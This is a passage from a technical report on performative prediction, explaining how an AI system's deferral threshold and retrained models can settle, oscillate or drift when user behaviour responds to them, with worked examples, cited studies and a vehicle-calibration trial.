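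This no longer holds if the operator minimises costs instead of keeping to a target. Suppose an error costs 20 times as much as a deferral, and k = −0.3, so that deferral drives hard tasks away. At λ = 0.667, the system gets 5 percent of its tasks wrong. Acting therefore costs as much as one deferral on average (20 × 0.05 = 1), and the operator sees no reason in the data to change the threshold. This is the only stable threshold, and it costs as much in total as deferring everything. At λ = 0.8, the total cost is 16 percent lower because the remaining tasks are much easier. But on those easier tasks acting costs less than deferring, so an operator who recalibrated would stop deferring altogether.

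### When no threshold is stable

At least one stable threshold exists whenever T has no jumps. The argument dates from the 1950s, when the economist Herbert Simon asked whether a published election forecast could come true even though voters react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the answer with a square. A line drawn from its left side to its right side without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal somewhere. If the line is the graph of T(λ), each point where it touches the diagonal is a stable threshold.

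With a single threshold, it is also easy to find a stable value by repeatedly halving the range. If T(λ) is above λ, there is a stable threshold above λ, and if it is below λ, there is one below. Seven trials narrow the range to less than 0.01. But in the example with k = 0.3, the first trial would be at 0.5, which is stable, so the search would end there without revealing that the system need not defer at all.

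Models with many parameters are much harder to stabilise. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that once the data respond strongly enough to the model, finding a stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. An operator who sets separate thresholds for many groups of customers could face a similar problem if each group's threshold affects what the other groups send.

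Jumps are common when people use their own cut-offs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In Wisconsin, students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Something similar could happen with deferral. Suppose a company tells its staff not to send hard cases to any assistant that defers 40 percent of tasks or more. The assistant gets 25 percent of its tasks wrong if λ is below 0.4 and 2 percent wrong otherwise. Calibrating on data from below 0.4 gives λ = 0.8, and calibrating on data from 0.4 or above gives λ = 0, so no threshold is stable. The best threshold is 0.4, which keeps the error rate at 1.2 percent, but an operator who recalibrated there would then move to 0.

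Farina and Perdomo showed that if the operator may choose at random among several models, a stable mixture always exists, however people respond. A mixture is stable if no single model would do better on the pooled data. Many ordinary learning methods produce such a mixture if the operator keeps all the intermediate models.

The same idea works for the assistant with the jump. If the operator uses λ = 0.39 in 27.5 percent of months and 0.40 in the rest, the assistant gets about 8.3 percent of the pooled tasks wrong, and calibrating on those tasks gives 0.40. But the error rate over all tasks is 15 percent in the months at 0.39, and the long-run average is about 5 percent. Using 0.40 every month would keep the error rate at 1.2 percent. The mixture meets the target on average and resists recalibration, but its error rate is much higher than that of the best single threshold.

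### How bad a stable point can be

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple version of their example, the operator chooses a number θ, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is

θ²/2 − θz.

If the operator chooses 0, the outcome is 0. If the outcome stayed at 0, any other choice θ would have a positive loss of θ²/2, so 0 is stable. But the outcome changes with the choice. With θ = 2, the outcome would be 1.5 and the loss would be 2 − 3 = −1. In general the loss is −θ²/4, so every other choice is better than 0, and the gap between 0 and the best choice grows without limit as the range of θ widens. Repeated retraining still leads the operator to 0, because each round multiplies θ by 0.75.

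A model's stability may also be no evidence that its loss is low. In another of their examples, the average outcome always equals the model's prediction, so every model is stable, although some have far higher losses than others.

These examples apply to an operator who minimises a loss. An operator who sets an error target is better protected if the inputs change smoothly with the threshold, because every stable threshold then meets the target. The lowest stable threshold is the best, and the risk is settling on a higher one and deferring needlessly.

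Good calibration does not rule out a bad outcome either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that when forecasts change outcomes but not inputs, a forecaster can achieve calibration however outcomes respond. The method runs an online algorithm that corrects its forecasts as outcomes arrive, then picks at random among the prediction rules the algorithm used. The calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes, about as fast as if forecasts had no influence on outcomes.

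Perdomo's warning is based on an example in which the forecast changes the probability of the event. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, the true probability is 1 percentage point higher than the forecast. Otherwise, it is 1 point lower, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is right on average and passes every calibration test that varies smoothly with the forecast. But these forecasts don't help predict which events will happen, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Forecasting 0 or 100 percent would make the outcome nearly certain and reduce the error to 0.01.

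A deferring system can have this problem if its confidence affects outcomes. For example, the telephone company might use a prediction of whether a customer will call again to decide who replies. Accurate predictions would then show only that the assistant had found a consistent pattern of replies and calls, and another pattern might lead to fewer calls. Calibrating on whether the draft is correct avoids this problem too.

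### Searching for the best threshold

To find the best threshold, an operator has to learn how inputs respond to different thresholds. Miller and colleagues propose first deploying a range of models to estimate how the data change from one to another, then using the estimate to calculate which model would have the lowest performative risk.

They tested this on simulated loan applicants who adjust their details to suit the bank's model. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a trial-and-error method that did not model the applicants' response had not converged after a million. Versions of ordinary retraining ended up less accurate than the two-stage method, even when applicants responded only slightly. However, the simulated applicants' details changed linearly with the model's parameters, exactly as the two-stage method assumed.

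Nobody knows how closely real responses follow such simple patterns. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) knew of no real-world dataset that records how inputs change across a range of deployed models. They distinguish two sources of error in an estimated response, having too few samples and assuming the wrong shape.

Both appear in the running example with k = 0.3. Suppose that at each trial threshold, the operator checks 1,000 of the tasks the system acts on. With trials at 0.5 and 0.6, the operator would find error rates of about 10 and 13 percent and could estimate k with a standard error of 0.14, nearly half the value of k. Trials at 0.3 and 0.7 would reduce the standard error to 0.03, but the operator does not know in advance that 0.3 is safe. If k were −0.3, the error rate over all tasks in the trial at 0.3 would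 be 11 percent, so only a small group of users should take part.

A straight line through the trial results predicts an error rate of −5 percent at λ = 0, which is impossible, so the line cannot hold all the way down to 0. It is still a good reason for the operator to try lower thresholds, but only a trial near 0 can establish what happens there.

One set of data can sometimes rule out the alternatives. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) uses a limit on how fast the data can change to bound the risk of undeployed models. Suppose the operator at λ = 0.5 has good reason to believe that e(λ) changes by at most 0.08 per unit of λ. Then e(0) is at least 0.06, and the operator can stop searching because every threshold below 0.5 would exceed the 5 percent target. With a limit of 0.3, the same data leave open the possibility that the system need not defer at all.

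The number of deployments often matters more than the amount of data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method reaches a stable mixture with fewer deployments. Each additional digit of precision adds a roughly constant number of deployments, whereas in earlier methods it multiplied the number by a constant. The stable mixture may still be far from optimal.

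All these methods also require knowing whether the system would have been right on the tasks it deferred. This is easy to estimate in the running example, because deferral is random and the tasks the system acts on represent the rest. But a real threshold defers the tasks with the lowest confidence, so the remaining tasks are not representative. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders who learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. It constructs a case in which retraining on accepted applicants alone moves the model as far as possible from the correct one, even though applicants do not respond to the model.

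Their remedy is to assume the worst about the missing outcomes, within whatever limits the lender can justify. This keeps each retraining step within a known distance of the step complete data would produce, and that distance shrinks as more outcomes become known. A deferring system can often take the simpler approach of checking its unsent drafts against the staff's answers, as in the randomised trial described earlier.

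### While people are still adjusting

So far, we have assumed that each threshold leads to one set of inputs, which arrives as soon as the operator adopts that threshold, but real responses take time. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers may adapt to a navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a bank's new model.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new inputs depend on the previous inputs as well as the current model. In one version, a fixed share of the population adjusts in each period. Suppose that in the running example the operator moves from λ = 0.5 to the best threshold, λ = 0, and a quarter of the remaining gap closes each month. The error rate is 7.8 percent in the first month, 6.1 in the second and 4.8 in the third, and it eventually falls to 1 percent. The error rate therefore has to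 exceed the target for two months before the new threshold meets it easily. If the operator recalibrated using data from the first month, it would raise λ to 0.35, although the original move was right.

Stability therefore needs a second condition, that the inputs have stopped changing. Brown and colleagues call a model and a distribution that satisfy both conditions a stable pair. One of their procedures retrains the model only once the population has nearly settled. In another version of their setup, some groups hear about changes later than others, so the operator would have to wait for the slowest group.

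The earlier definitions of stable and best still apply to the long run if the inputs always settle in the same place for a given threshold, but the inputs may not do so. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), groups of users grow or shrink depending on how accurately the model serves them, so today's mix of users affects tomorrow's. In Johari and Schmit's more extreme case, users leave for good when a service exceeds their tolerance. Suppose the users with easy tasks left permanently when the operator deferred half of all tasks. Lowering λ to 0 would not bring them back, and the error rate would stay at 10 percent. An operator who started at λ = 0 could have kept the error rate at 1 percent without deferring anything, but the best threshold for the operator who started at 0.5 is now 0.5.

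## When does repeated recalibration settle, oscillate or drift to an extreme?

Repeated recalibration settles if a small change in the current threshold leads to a smaller change in the next one. If it leads to a larger change, the threshold moves away from the value that recalibration would leave unchanged. It may swing back and forth around that value in growing steps, or drift in one direction until it reaches a value where it settles or a limit such as 0. The threshold swings when more deferral leads people to send tasks with a lower error rate, and drifts when more deferral leads them to send tasks with a higher error rate.

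### Why weak feedback settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved the basic result for models that an operator retrains in rounds. In each round, the operator deploys a model with parameters θ, collects data from D(θ) and fits the next model to those data. Three numbers matter:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that cases would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
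- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or a data point change.
- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a large γ means a sharp minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

To see why, suppose two operators deploy models that are a distance d apart. Their data then differ by at most εd, so for any given model the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. The first operator's next model is the one where the slope is zero on its own data, so the slope there on the second operator's data is at most βεd. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, this model is at most βεd/γ from the one that minimizes the second operator's loss. The two new models are therefore at most ρd apart, where ρ = εβ/γ.

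If ρ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together. A stable model doesn't change between rounds, so every other model moves toward it. With ρ = 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance to less than a hundredth of its initial value. With ρ = 0.9, this takes up to 44 rounds, or eleven years for an operator that retrains every quarter. In the coin example from the previous section, each round multiplies the distance by 0.2, so a forecaster who starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24 and then 0.248, approaching 0.25.

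*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rate is the best possible in general, by constructing a problem in which retraining approaches the stable model no faster than the theorem guarantees.

### Loops that never settle

Perdomo and colleagues showed that each condition of the theorem is necessary by giving examples that violate one condition at a time. In the simplest, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who predicts 0 observes 1, switches to 1, observes 0 and switches back. The best forecast is 1/2, but retraining never reaches it. Because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses 1/2, no finite ε bounds how much the data change per unit change in the forecast. The same kind of jump occurs for the assistant whose users stop sending hard cases when deferral reaches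 40 percent, and its threshold alternates between 0 and 0.8.

Retraining can also alternate when the outcome responds smoothly and very weakly to the operator's choice. Suppose an operator chooses θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ with ε > 0, and the loss is yθ. At θ = 0 the outcome is 0, so every choice has the same loss and the operator has no reason to move. If θ is even slightly positive, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That choice makes y negative, so the operator moves to θ = 1. The choices alternate between 1 and −1 however small ε is, because the loss has no curvature, so its minimum can jump from one end to the other.

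When outcomes respond too strongly to the model, repeated retraining can diverge instead. Suppose the outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the current model's prediction. Retraining with a squared loss then makes the next prediction 1 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, the prediction settles at 2. If ε = 1, it grows by 1 in every round and no stable model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 loan applicants from a public dataset. Applicants could alter three of their ten features, including the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. A parameter ε set how much they changed these features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to converge when it was large. In a version with only two features, the models visibly oscillated.

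Only the smallest value in the main simulation, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. A variant that took one gradient step per round, instead of fully refitting the model, converged for small ε even though no value met its condition. The theorem covers the worst problem that its three numbers allow, and a particular problem can settle without meeting the condition. An operator who finds that the condition fails therefore still doesn't know whether recalibration will settle.

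For models with many parameters, the boundary at ρ = 1 still matters. Ordinary retraining slows down as ρ approaches 1. Farina and Perdomo's method finds a stable mixture of models and averages their parameters, which gives a single stable model even when ρ is exactly 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* gives an efficient method that works very slightly above 1, but no efficient method is likely to exist much beyond that. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single threshold, because the halving search works however steep T is, as long as T has no jumps.

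### A slope test for thresholds

The theorem concerns an operator who minimises a loss, but similar reasoning works for one who calibrates a threshold to an error target. Recall that r(a, b) is the error rate when a system with threshold b meets the inputs that arrive under threshold a. Calibration chooses b = T(a) so that r(a, b) = α. If a changes slightly, b has to change by just enough to keep the error rate at α. This gives the slope

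T′ = −(∂r/∂a) ÷ (∂r/∂b).

The numerator is the effect of people's response on the error rate, with the system's threshold held fixed. The denominator is the effect of the system's threshold on the error rate, with the tasks held fixed. The numerator plays the same role as εβ in the theorem, and the denominator the same role as γ.

Near a stable threshold, each full recalibration multiplies the distance to it by about T′, so the threshold settles if |T′| < 1. If T′ is between 0 and 1, the threshold approaches the stable value from one side. If T′ is between −1 and 0, it swings across the stable value in shrinking steps. The swings grow if T′ is below −1, and the threshold drifts away in one direction if T′ is above 1.

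Raising b lowers the error rate on fixed tasks, so ∂r/∂b is negative and T′ has the same sign as ∂r/∂a. That sign depends on how the error rate over all tasks changes. This rate rose when half the telephone company's disputes stopped coming, so that response gives a positive slope, even though the remaining questions were easier on average.

The slope is steep when few wrong drafts have a confidence close to λ, because the threshold must then move far to remove one more error. In the first billing example, λ was 0.84, the fifth-highest score. If one of the 99 correct drafts had instead been wrong, with a confidence of 0.95, λ would have been 0.88. An operator with more data can estimate how many wrong drafts lie near the threshold, but cannot increase their number.

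### Four runs of the same example

In the running example, the system makes errors on a share e(λ) = 0.10 + k(λ − 0.5) of the tasks it acts on, and the target is errors on 5 percent of all tasks. At the stable threshold λ = 0.5, ∂r/∂a is 0.5k and ∂r/∂b is −0.10, so T′ = 5k. Full recalibration therefore settles there if k is between −0.2 and 0.2. The table shows four runs in which people fully adjust before each recalibration.

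| Recalibrations so far | k = −0.1, from 0.4 | k = −0.3, from 0.4 | k = 0.3, from 0.55 | k = 0.3, from 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.412 |
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.235 | 0.582 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.721 | 0.599 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.494 | 0 | 0.614 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.800 | 0.627 | 0 |
| Long run | 0.5 | 0 and 0.8 in turn | 0.667 | 0 |

With k = −0.1, the slope is −0.5, so each swing is about half as large as the one before. The actual error rate goes from 6.6 percent to 4.3, 5.4 and 4.8 percent as the threshold settles.

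With k = −0.3, the slope is −1.5. The system soon alternates between deferring nothing, with an error rate of 25 percent, and deferring 80 percent of tasks, with an error rate of 0.2 percent. If it receives the same number of tasks in each period, its average error rate is 12.6 percent, about two and a half times the target. Yet every threshold meets the target on the data the operator used to choose it. When the system defers 80 percent of tasks, people send it such easy ones that it appears to need no deferral.

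With k = 0.3, the slope of T at 0.5 is 1.5, and the starting threshold determines the outcome. A system that starts at 0.45 stops deferring after three recalibrations, and its error rate falls to 1 percent. A system that starts at 0.55 ends up deferring two-thirds of its tasks. At the stable threshold of 0.667 the slope is 0.67, so it attracts nearby thresholds, but none that start below 0.5. If T has no jumps, there is always at least one non-attracting threshold between two attracting ones.

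The upward drift is hard to notice. The error rate over all tasks never exceeds 5.21 percent on the way from 0.55 to 0.667, so each recalibration looks like a small correction for a small excess. Meanwhile, the error rate among tasks acted on rises from 11.5 to 15 percent.

An operator can estimate the slope by changing the threshold slightly and comparing the effect with what the old data predicted. Near a stable threshold,

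actual change in the error rate ÷ predicted change = 1 − T′.

Suppose the operator raises λ from 0.50 to 0.52 and waits for people to adjust. Based on the old data, the operator expects the error rate to fall from 5.0 to 4.8 percent. If k = −0.3, it actually falls to 4.5 percent, about 2.4 times as far, which suggests a slope T′ of −1.4. If k = 0.3, it rises to 5.1 percent. Whenever more deferral raises the error rate, T′ is above 1 and recalibration will move the threshold away from the fixed point.

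Such small changes are difficult to measure. With 5,000 checked tasks, an error rate near 5 percent has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, as large as the difference between 4.8 and 4.5 percent. Raising λ to 0.6 would make the effect much clearer. With k = −0.3, the old data would predict 4.0 percent and the operator would observe 2.8, giving an estimated slope of −1.2. This estimate is less accurate because the slope changes over that distance, but it still shows that full recalibration would overshoot.

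### Moving only part of the way

An operator can reduce overshooting by moving only a fraction γ of the way to the threshold that calibration recommends. (This γ is a step size and has nothing to do with the curvature in the retraining theorem.) The rule is

next λ = (1 − γ)λ + γT(λ),

and its slope at a stable threshold is

1 − γ + γT′.

If γ is 0.5, a slope of −1.5 becomes −0.25. With k = −0.3 and a starting threshold of 0.4, the threshold then moves to 0.508, 0.498 and 0.501 instead of oscillating permanently. It also settles when it starts at 0 or 0.8.

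In general, partial updates stop an oscillation if the step size γ is below 2/(1 − T′), which is 0.8 when the slope T′ is −1.5. With γ = 0.9, the threshold ends up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.71. Smaller steps work for steeper slopes, but very small steps leave the error rate away from its target for longer.

No step size stabilises a threshold with T′ above 1. If T′ is 1.5, the new slope is 1 + 0.5γ, which exceeds 1 for any step size, so a smaller step only slows the drift. The halving search can find this threshold because it uses only the direction of the recommended change, but ordinary recalibration would soon move away from it. This does no harm in the running example, because the system does better at a threshold of 0. Later sections describe updates with a safety margin and adjustments after every case, which change the rule in other ways.

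When people adjust slowly, the effect is the same as a partial update. Suppose people close a share p of the gap between their current behavior and full adjustment before each recalibration, and the operator always calibrates fully on the latest inputs. The inputs then follow the partial-update rule with p in place of γ. If a quarter of the remaining gap closes each month and T′ is −1.5, the slope is 0.38 for monthly recalibration and −0.45 for quarterly recalibration, so both settle. For yearly recalibration it is −1.42, because people have almost completely adjusted by then, and the threshold oscillates. An operator who waits for people to adjust sees the current threshold's effects more accurately, but may need a smaller step to avoid oscillation.

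Calibrating on older data as well as the latest round also dampens the response. Khorsandi and colleagues studied retraining on the average of the last two rounds, using a version of the theory that measures changes in predictions instead of parameters. In that version, retraining on the latest data alone is certain to converge only if a measure of feedback strength similar to ρ is below 1. Under an additional assumption, averaging two rounds raised this limit to about 1.155. In a credit simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment. Longer windows reduced it further, but by less each time.

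The gain can be larger for a single threshold. If the operator pools equal numbers of tasks from the last two rounds, recalibration settles for any slope between −2 and 1, instead of only between −1 and 1. With k = −0.3, the threshold oscillates around 0.5 and slowly settles there. Recalibration still does not settle for slopes above 1.

An operator could go further and retrain on all past data. In the example where forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo showed that this makes the forecasts approach 1/2, the best forecast. After 100 rounds, the forecast is within 0.01 of 1/2. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, so the forecast changes less each time. But the forecaster also becomes slow to respond to changes that have nothing to do with the forecasts, such as a new tariff in the telephone company's case.

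### Settling with limited data

With a finite sample, the threshold never completely stops moving. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on samples ends up within a chosen distance of the stable model if the feedback is weaker than half the usual limit. The number of cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, but a single threshold needs far fewer.

Suppose the operator in the running example checks 1,000 drafts before each recalibration, including drafts for deferred tasks. Near 0.5, sampling error alone gives the recommended threshold a standard deviation of 0.047. The feedback then passes part of each deviation on to later rounds, so the long-run standard deviation is about

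0.047 ÷ √(1 − T′²).

This is 0.055 for a slope of −0.5 and 0.11 for a slope of −0.9. At −0.9, the threshold often moves by 0.1 or more although the loop is stable, and an operator could easily mistake this for a permanent oscillation. Moving the threshold only halfway to its new value each time reduces the figure for a slope of −0.5 to 0.024, because it dampens both the noise and the feedback.

Where T′ is above 1, sampling error can determine the outcome. With k = 0.3, an operator who starts at exactly 0.5 is about equally likely to get a first recommendation above or below 0.5. Two companies with identical systems and customers could therefore diverge, with one deferring nothing and the other two-thirds of its tasks.

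### Several systems that share users

Thresholds that would each settle alone may not settle when several systems affect one another's inputs. Suppose customers switch between two telephone companies. If one company's threshold is 0.01 above its stable value, this raises its own next threshold by 0.005 and the other company's by 0.006. Alone, each company's threshold would settle, because its slope is 0.5. But if both start 0.01 too high, both are 0.011 too high after the next recalibration, and they keep drifting further from their stable values.

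*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) analyses this situation for several learners that retrain their models at the same time. A matrix records how strongly each learner's model can move every other learner's next model. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which the network eventually multiplies a disturbance in each round, and in the example it is 1.1. If the spectral radius is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable set of models from any start. With one learner, this condition is the same as the original theorem's.

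Mahrous and Di Pietro's test can show that retraining converges in more networks than earlier tests could, because those reduced all the influences to one total. Suppose 25 learners form a ring in which each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.5. The spectral radius is 0.5, which is below 1, so retraining converges. An earlier test multiplies 0.5 by √25 and gets 2.5, which is too high to guarantee convergence. They also constructed networks with a spectral radius above 1 in which every method that relies on local information keeps losing accuracy for a long time. As with the single-learner theorem, this is a worst case, and other networks above 1 may still settle.

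Repeated recalibration can also produce more complicated patterns than alternation. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied learners that gradually adjust their models, at fixed learning rates, to predict an outcome that falls as their predictions rise. This happens, for example, when hedge funds' trades counteract the price movements they forecast. With small enough learning rates, the learners converge to a stable point that is also optimal. But with two features and any fixed learning rate, the process becomes chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough. There is then an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

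A single learner can also cause chaos if it has enough influence. In one simulation, the combined influence was 14 and the learning rate was 0.05. The stable point was 0.7, but the model and its loss moved erratically. Applying the slope test to the simulation's formula gives −2.15, well below −1. Lowering the learning rate below about 0.032 would bring the slope above −1, which fits the reported finding that the model settled at 0.7 when the learning rate was small enough.

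Full recalibration of one threshold cannot become chaotic if the recommended threshold T has no jumps and either always rises or always falls as the current threshold λ increases. If T always rises, the threshold moves steadily towards a stable value, and if T always falls, it either settles or gets closer to alternating between two values. Partial updates can become chaotic when T falls, because a higher current threshold raises the next one directly but also lowers the recommendation used to update it. A step size that is slightly too large could therefore produce irregular movements that look like random changes in demand.

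### Recalibrating among vehicles that react

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tested repeated conformal calibration on simulated vehicles. Each vehicle predicts where the others will go and plans a path around them. Conformal prediction puts a safety margin around these predictions, based on how wrong they were in past runs. A wider margin makes the vehicle more cautious, much as a larger λ does. It also changes how the other vehicles move, so the errors from past runs no longer describe the new situation.

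Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the vehicles with the current margins and record their movements.
2. Calculate new margins from the prediction errors in those runs.
3. Move a fraction γ of the way from the current margins to the new ones.
4. Stop when the difference between the new and current margins is small enough.

Binny and Dixit proved that full updates converge if L_MPC × L_CP < 1. L_MPC is an upper limit on how much the vehicles' movements change per unit change in the margin (MPC is model predictive control, the planning method). L_CP is an upper limit on how much the calibrated margin changes per unit change in the movements. The product of the two is an upper limit on the size of the slope T′. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this seems too optimistic. If few past errors are close to the margin, a small change in the data can move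 the margin a long way, as the single extra mistake did in the billing example. They also did not measure L_MPC, so the proof does not show that the condition held in their trials.

In the first trial, two vehicles crossed a circle from roughly opposite sides, and only one of them used a margin. At most 15 percent of the actual positions were supposed to fall outside the margin. In the second trial, three vehicles all used margins, and the limit was 10 percent. One-off calibration used 1,000 runs from before the vehicles had margins, while the repeated methods used 250 runs in each of four rounds. One repeated method also retrained the prediction model in each round. Success means that the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

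| Trial and method | Positions outside the margin | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0.30% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, repeated with retraining | 4.10% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, no margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 40.40% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
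| Three vehicles, repeated | 11.03% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, repeated with retraining | 7.10% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

One-off calibration was far too cautious in the trial with two vehicles, where the vehicle made long detours and sometimes deadlocked. In the trial with three, it was not nearly cautious enough, and 40.40 percent of positions fell outside the margins, four times the limit. Widening the margins could not have corrected both results, because the feedback changed the error rate in opposite directions in the two trials.

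Calibrating on more data from before the margins were used did not help. The repeated methods without retraining had used 250 such runs by the end of their first round, when 0.20 percent of positions fell outside the margin with two vehicles and 40.90 percent with three. The figures for 1,000 runs were almost the same.

Later rounds corrected most of the mismatch. With two vehicles, the share outside the margin went from 0.20 percent to 16.60, then 12.25, then 12.35 percent. This looks like a loop with a negative slope, which overshoots once and then settles. The overshoot raised the collision rate from 0 to 6.5 percent in the second round, before it fell to 0.5 percent. With three vehicles, the share outside the margin went from 40.90 percent to 9.78, then 11.90, then 11.03 percent. The final figure is slightly above the 10 percent limit, and the success rate was no better than with one-off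 calibration. Retraining the prediction model as well gave better results, but this makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from recalibration.

The three-vehicle method without retraining met its stopping rule after about four rounds. When Binny and Dixit let it run longer, the margins started moving again and swung back and forth, which they took to mean that the fixed point was unstable. They tried step sizes of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the swings were most pronounced with the larger ones. This fits the slope test, since a step of 0.9 can stop an oscillation only if the original slope is above about −1.2, while a step of 0.2 can do so for slopes down to −9. But those limits are for a single threshold, and each vehicle had ten margins, one for each future time step, which could affect one another and those of the other vehicles. Some of the remaining movement may also have been sampling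 error.

A small update does not mean that the loop is stable, although stopping when updates become small is normal practice in retraining, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues. In the running example with k = 0.3, no recalibration on the way from 0.55 to 0.667 moves the threshold by more than 0.017. An operator who stopped at changes below 0.02 would immediately conclude that 0.55 was stable. Moving the threshold on purpose and checking whether recalibration brings it back is more informative. From 0.70 it would return towards 0.667, whereas from 0.52 it would move further away from 0.5.

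## Does the loop make a system overconfident?

Here, a system is overconfident if its actual error rate is higher than its calibration data predicted. Changing the threshold can make a system overconfident or underconfident, and recalibrating on correctly labelled data from the new threshold corrects either problem. If overconfidence persists after repeated recalibration, there must be another cause. The best documented is that people who see a system's answer before giving their own miss many of its errors, so the new data also understate the error rate.

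### The gap after a change of threshold

Suppose an operator moves from threshold a to threshold b. The data collected under a predict an error rate of r(a, b), but the operator experiences r(b, b). The difference is

gap = r(b, b) − r(a, b).

This is the quantity that the randomised trial described earlier would measure. For a small move it is approximately

(b − a) × ∂r/∂a,

where ∂r/∂a is again the effect of people's response on the error rate, with the system's own threshold held fixed. Relaxing the threshold makes b − a negative. The gap is then positive, and the system overconfident, if less deferral attracts tasks that lead to more errors. If less deferral attracts easier tasks, the gap is negative and the prediction was too cautious. Raising the threshold reverses both signs.

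In the running example, a system with threshold b acts on a share 1 − b of its tasks, so the gap is (1 − b) × (e(b) − e(a)). More deferral makes the incoming tasks easier when k is −0.3 and harder when k is 0.3.

| k | Change in λ | Predicted error rate | Actual error rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.8 to 0 | 1.0% | 25.0% | +24.0 |
| −0.3 | 0 to 0.8 | 5.0% | 0.2% | −4.8 |
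| 0.3 | 0.667 to 0 | 15.0% | 1.0% | −14.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.667 | 0.3% | 5.0% | +4.7 |

The data in the first row come from a time when deferral kept the hard tasks away, so they suggest that the system could stop deferring and still be well within the 5 percent target. But the hard tasks return once the system stops deferring.

When the threshold moves back, the difficulty of the tasks changes by just as much, but the system then acts on only a fifth of them, so the gap is a fifth as large. The two gaps therefore don't cancel in a loop that alternates between these thresholds. The predicted error rate averages 3 percent, while the actual rate averages 12.6 percent.

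With a real confidence threshold, whether the telephone company's predicted error rate is too low or too high also depends on where the new threshold lies, because disputes raise the actual rate only if λ is low enough to let many of them through. Suppose customers have stopped sending disputes, and a lower λ would bring back enough of them to make up a fifth of all questions. If the lower λ lets through 9 wrong replies per 100 disputes and 5 per 100 routine questions, the company predicts an error rate of 5.0 percent from its routine questions, but the actual rate is 5.8 percent.

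### Why an overshoot does not last

Once the operator has data from threshold b, the predicted error rate for b is r(b, b), which is also the actual rate, so the gap between them is zero. An operator who stops deferring and finds an error rate of 25 percent may overreact in the next round, but will not still believe that the rate is 1 percent.

The correction takes longer if people adjust slowly. Suppose the operator lowers λ from 0.8 to 0 and keeps it there, and people make a quarter of the remaining change in their tasks each month. The error rate is 7 percent in the first month, 11.5 percent in the second and 14.9 percent in the third. An estimate from each month's data is too low for the next month, by 4.5 points and then by 3.4, and the gap shrinks toward zero as people finish adjusting.

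Lasting overconfidence therefore requires something to be wrong with the new data themselves. Errors may stay unseen because nobody checks the drafts of deferred tasks, for example, or the people who do check may miss some of them. If they find only a share c of the errors and never object to a correct answer, then an operator who brings the measured error rate down to α has an actual error rate of

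α ÷ c.

In the version of the running example where people ignore the threshold, the system gets 10 percent of tasks wrong. Reviewers who find 60 percent of those errors report an error rate of 6 percent. The operator then needs to defer only a sixth of the tasks to bring the measured rate down to 5 percent, but the actual rate is 8.3 percent, and next quarter's data will show 5 percent again.

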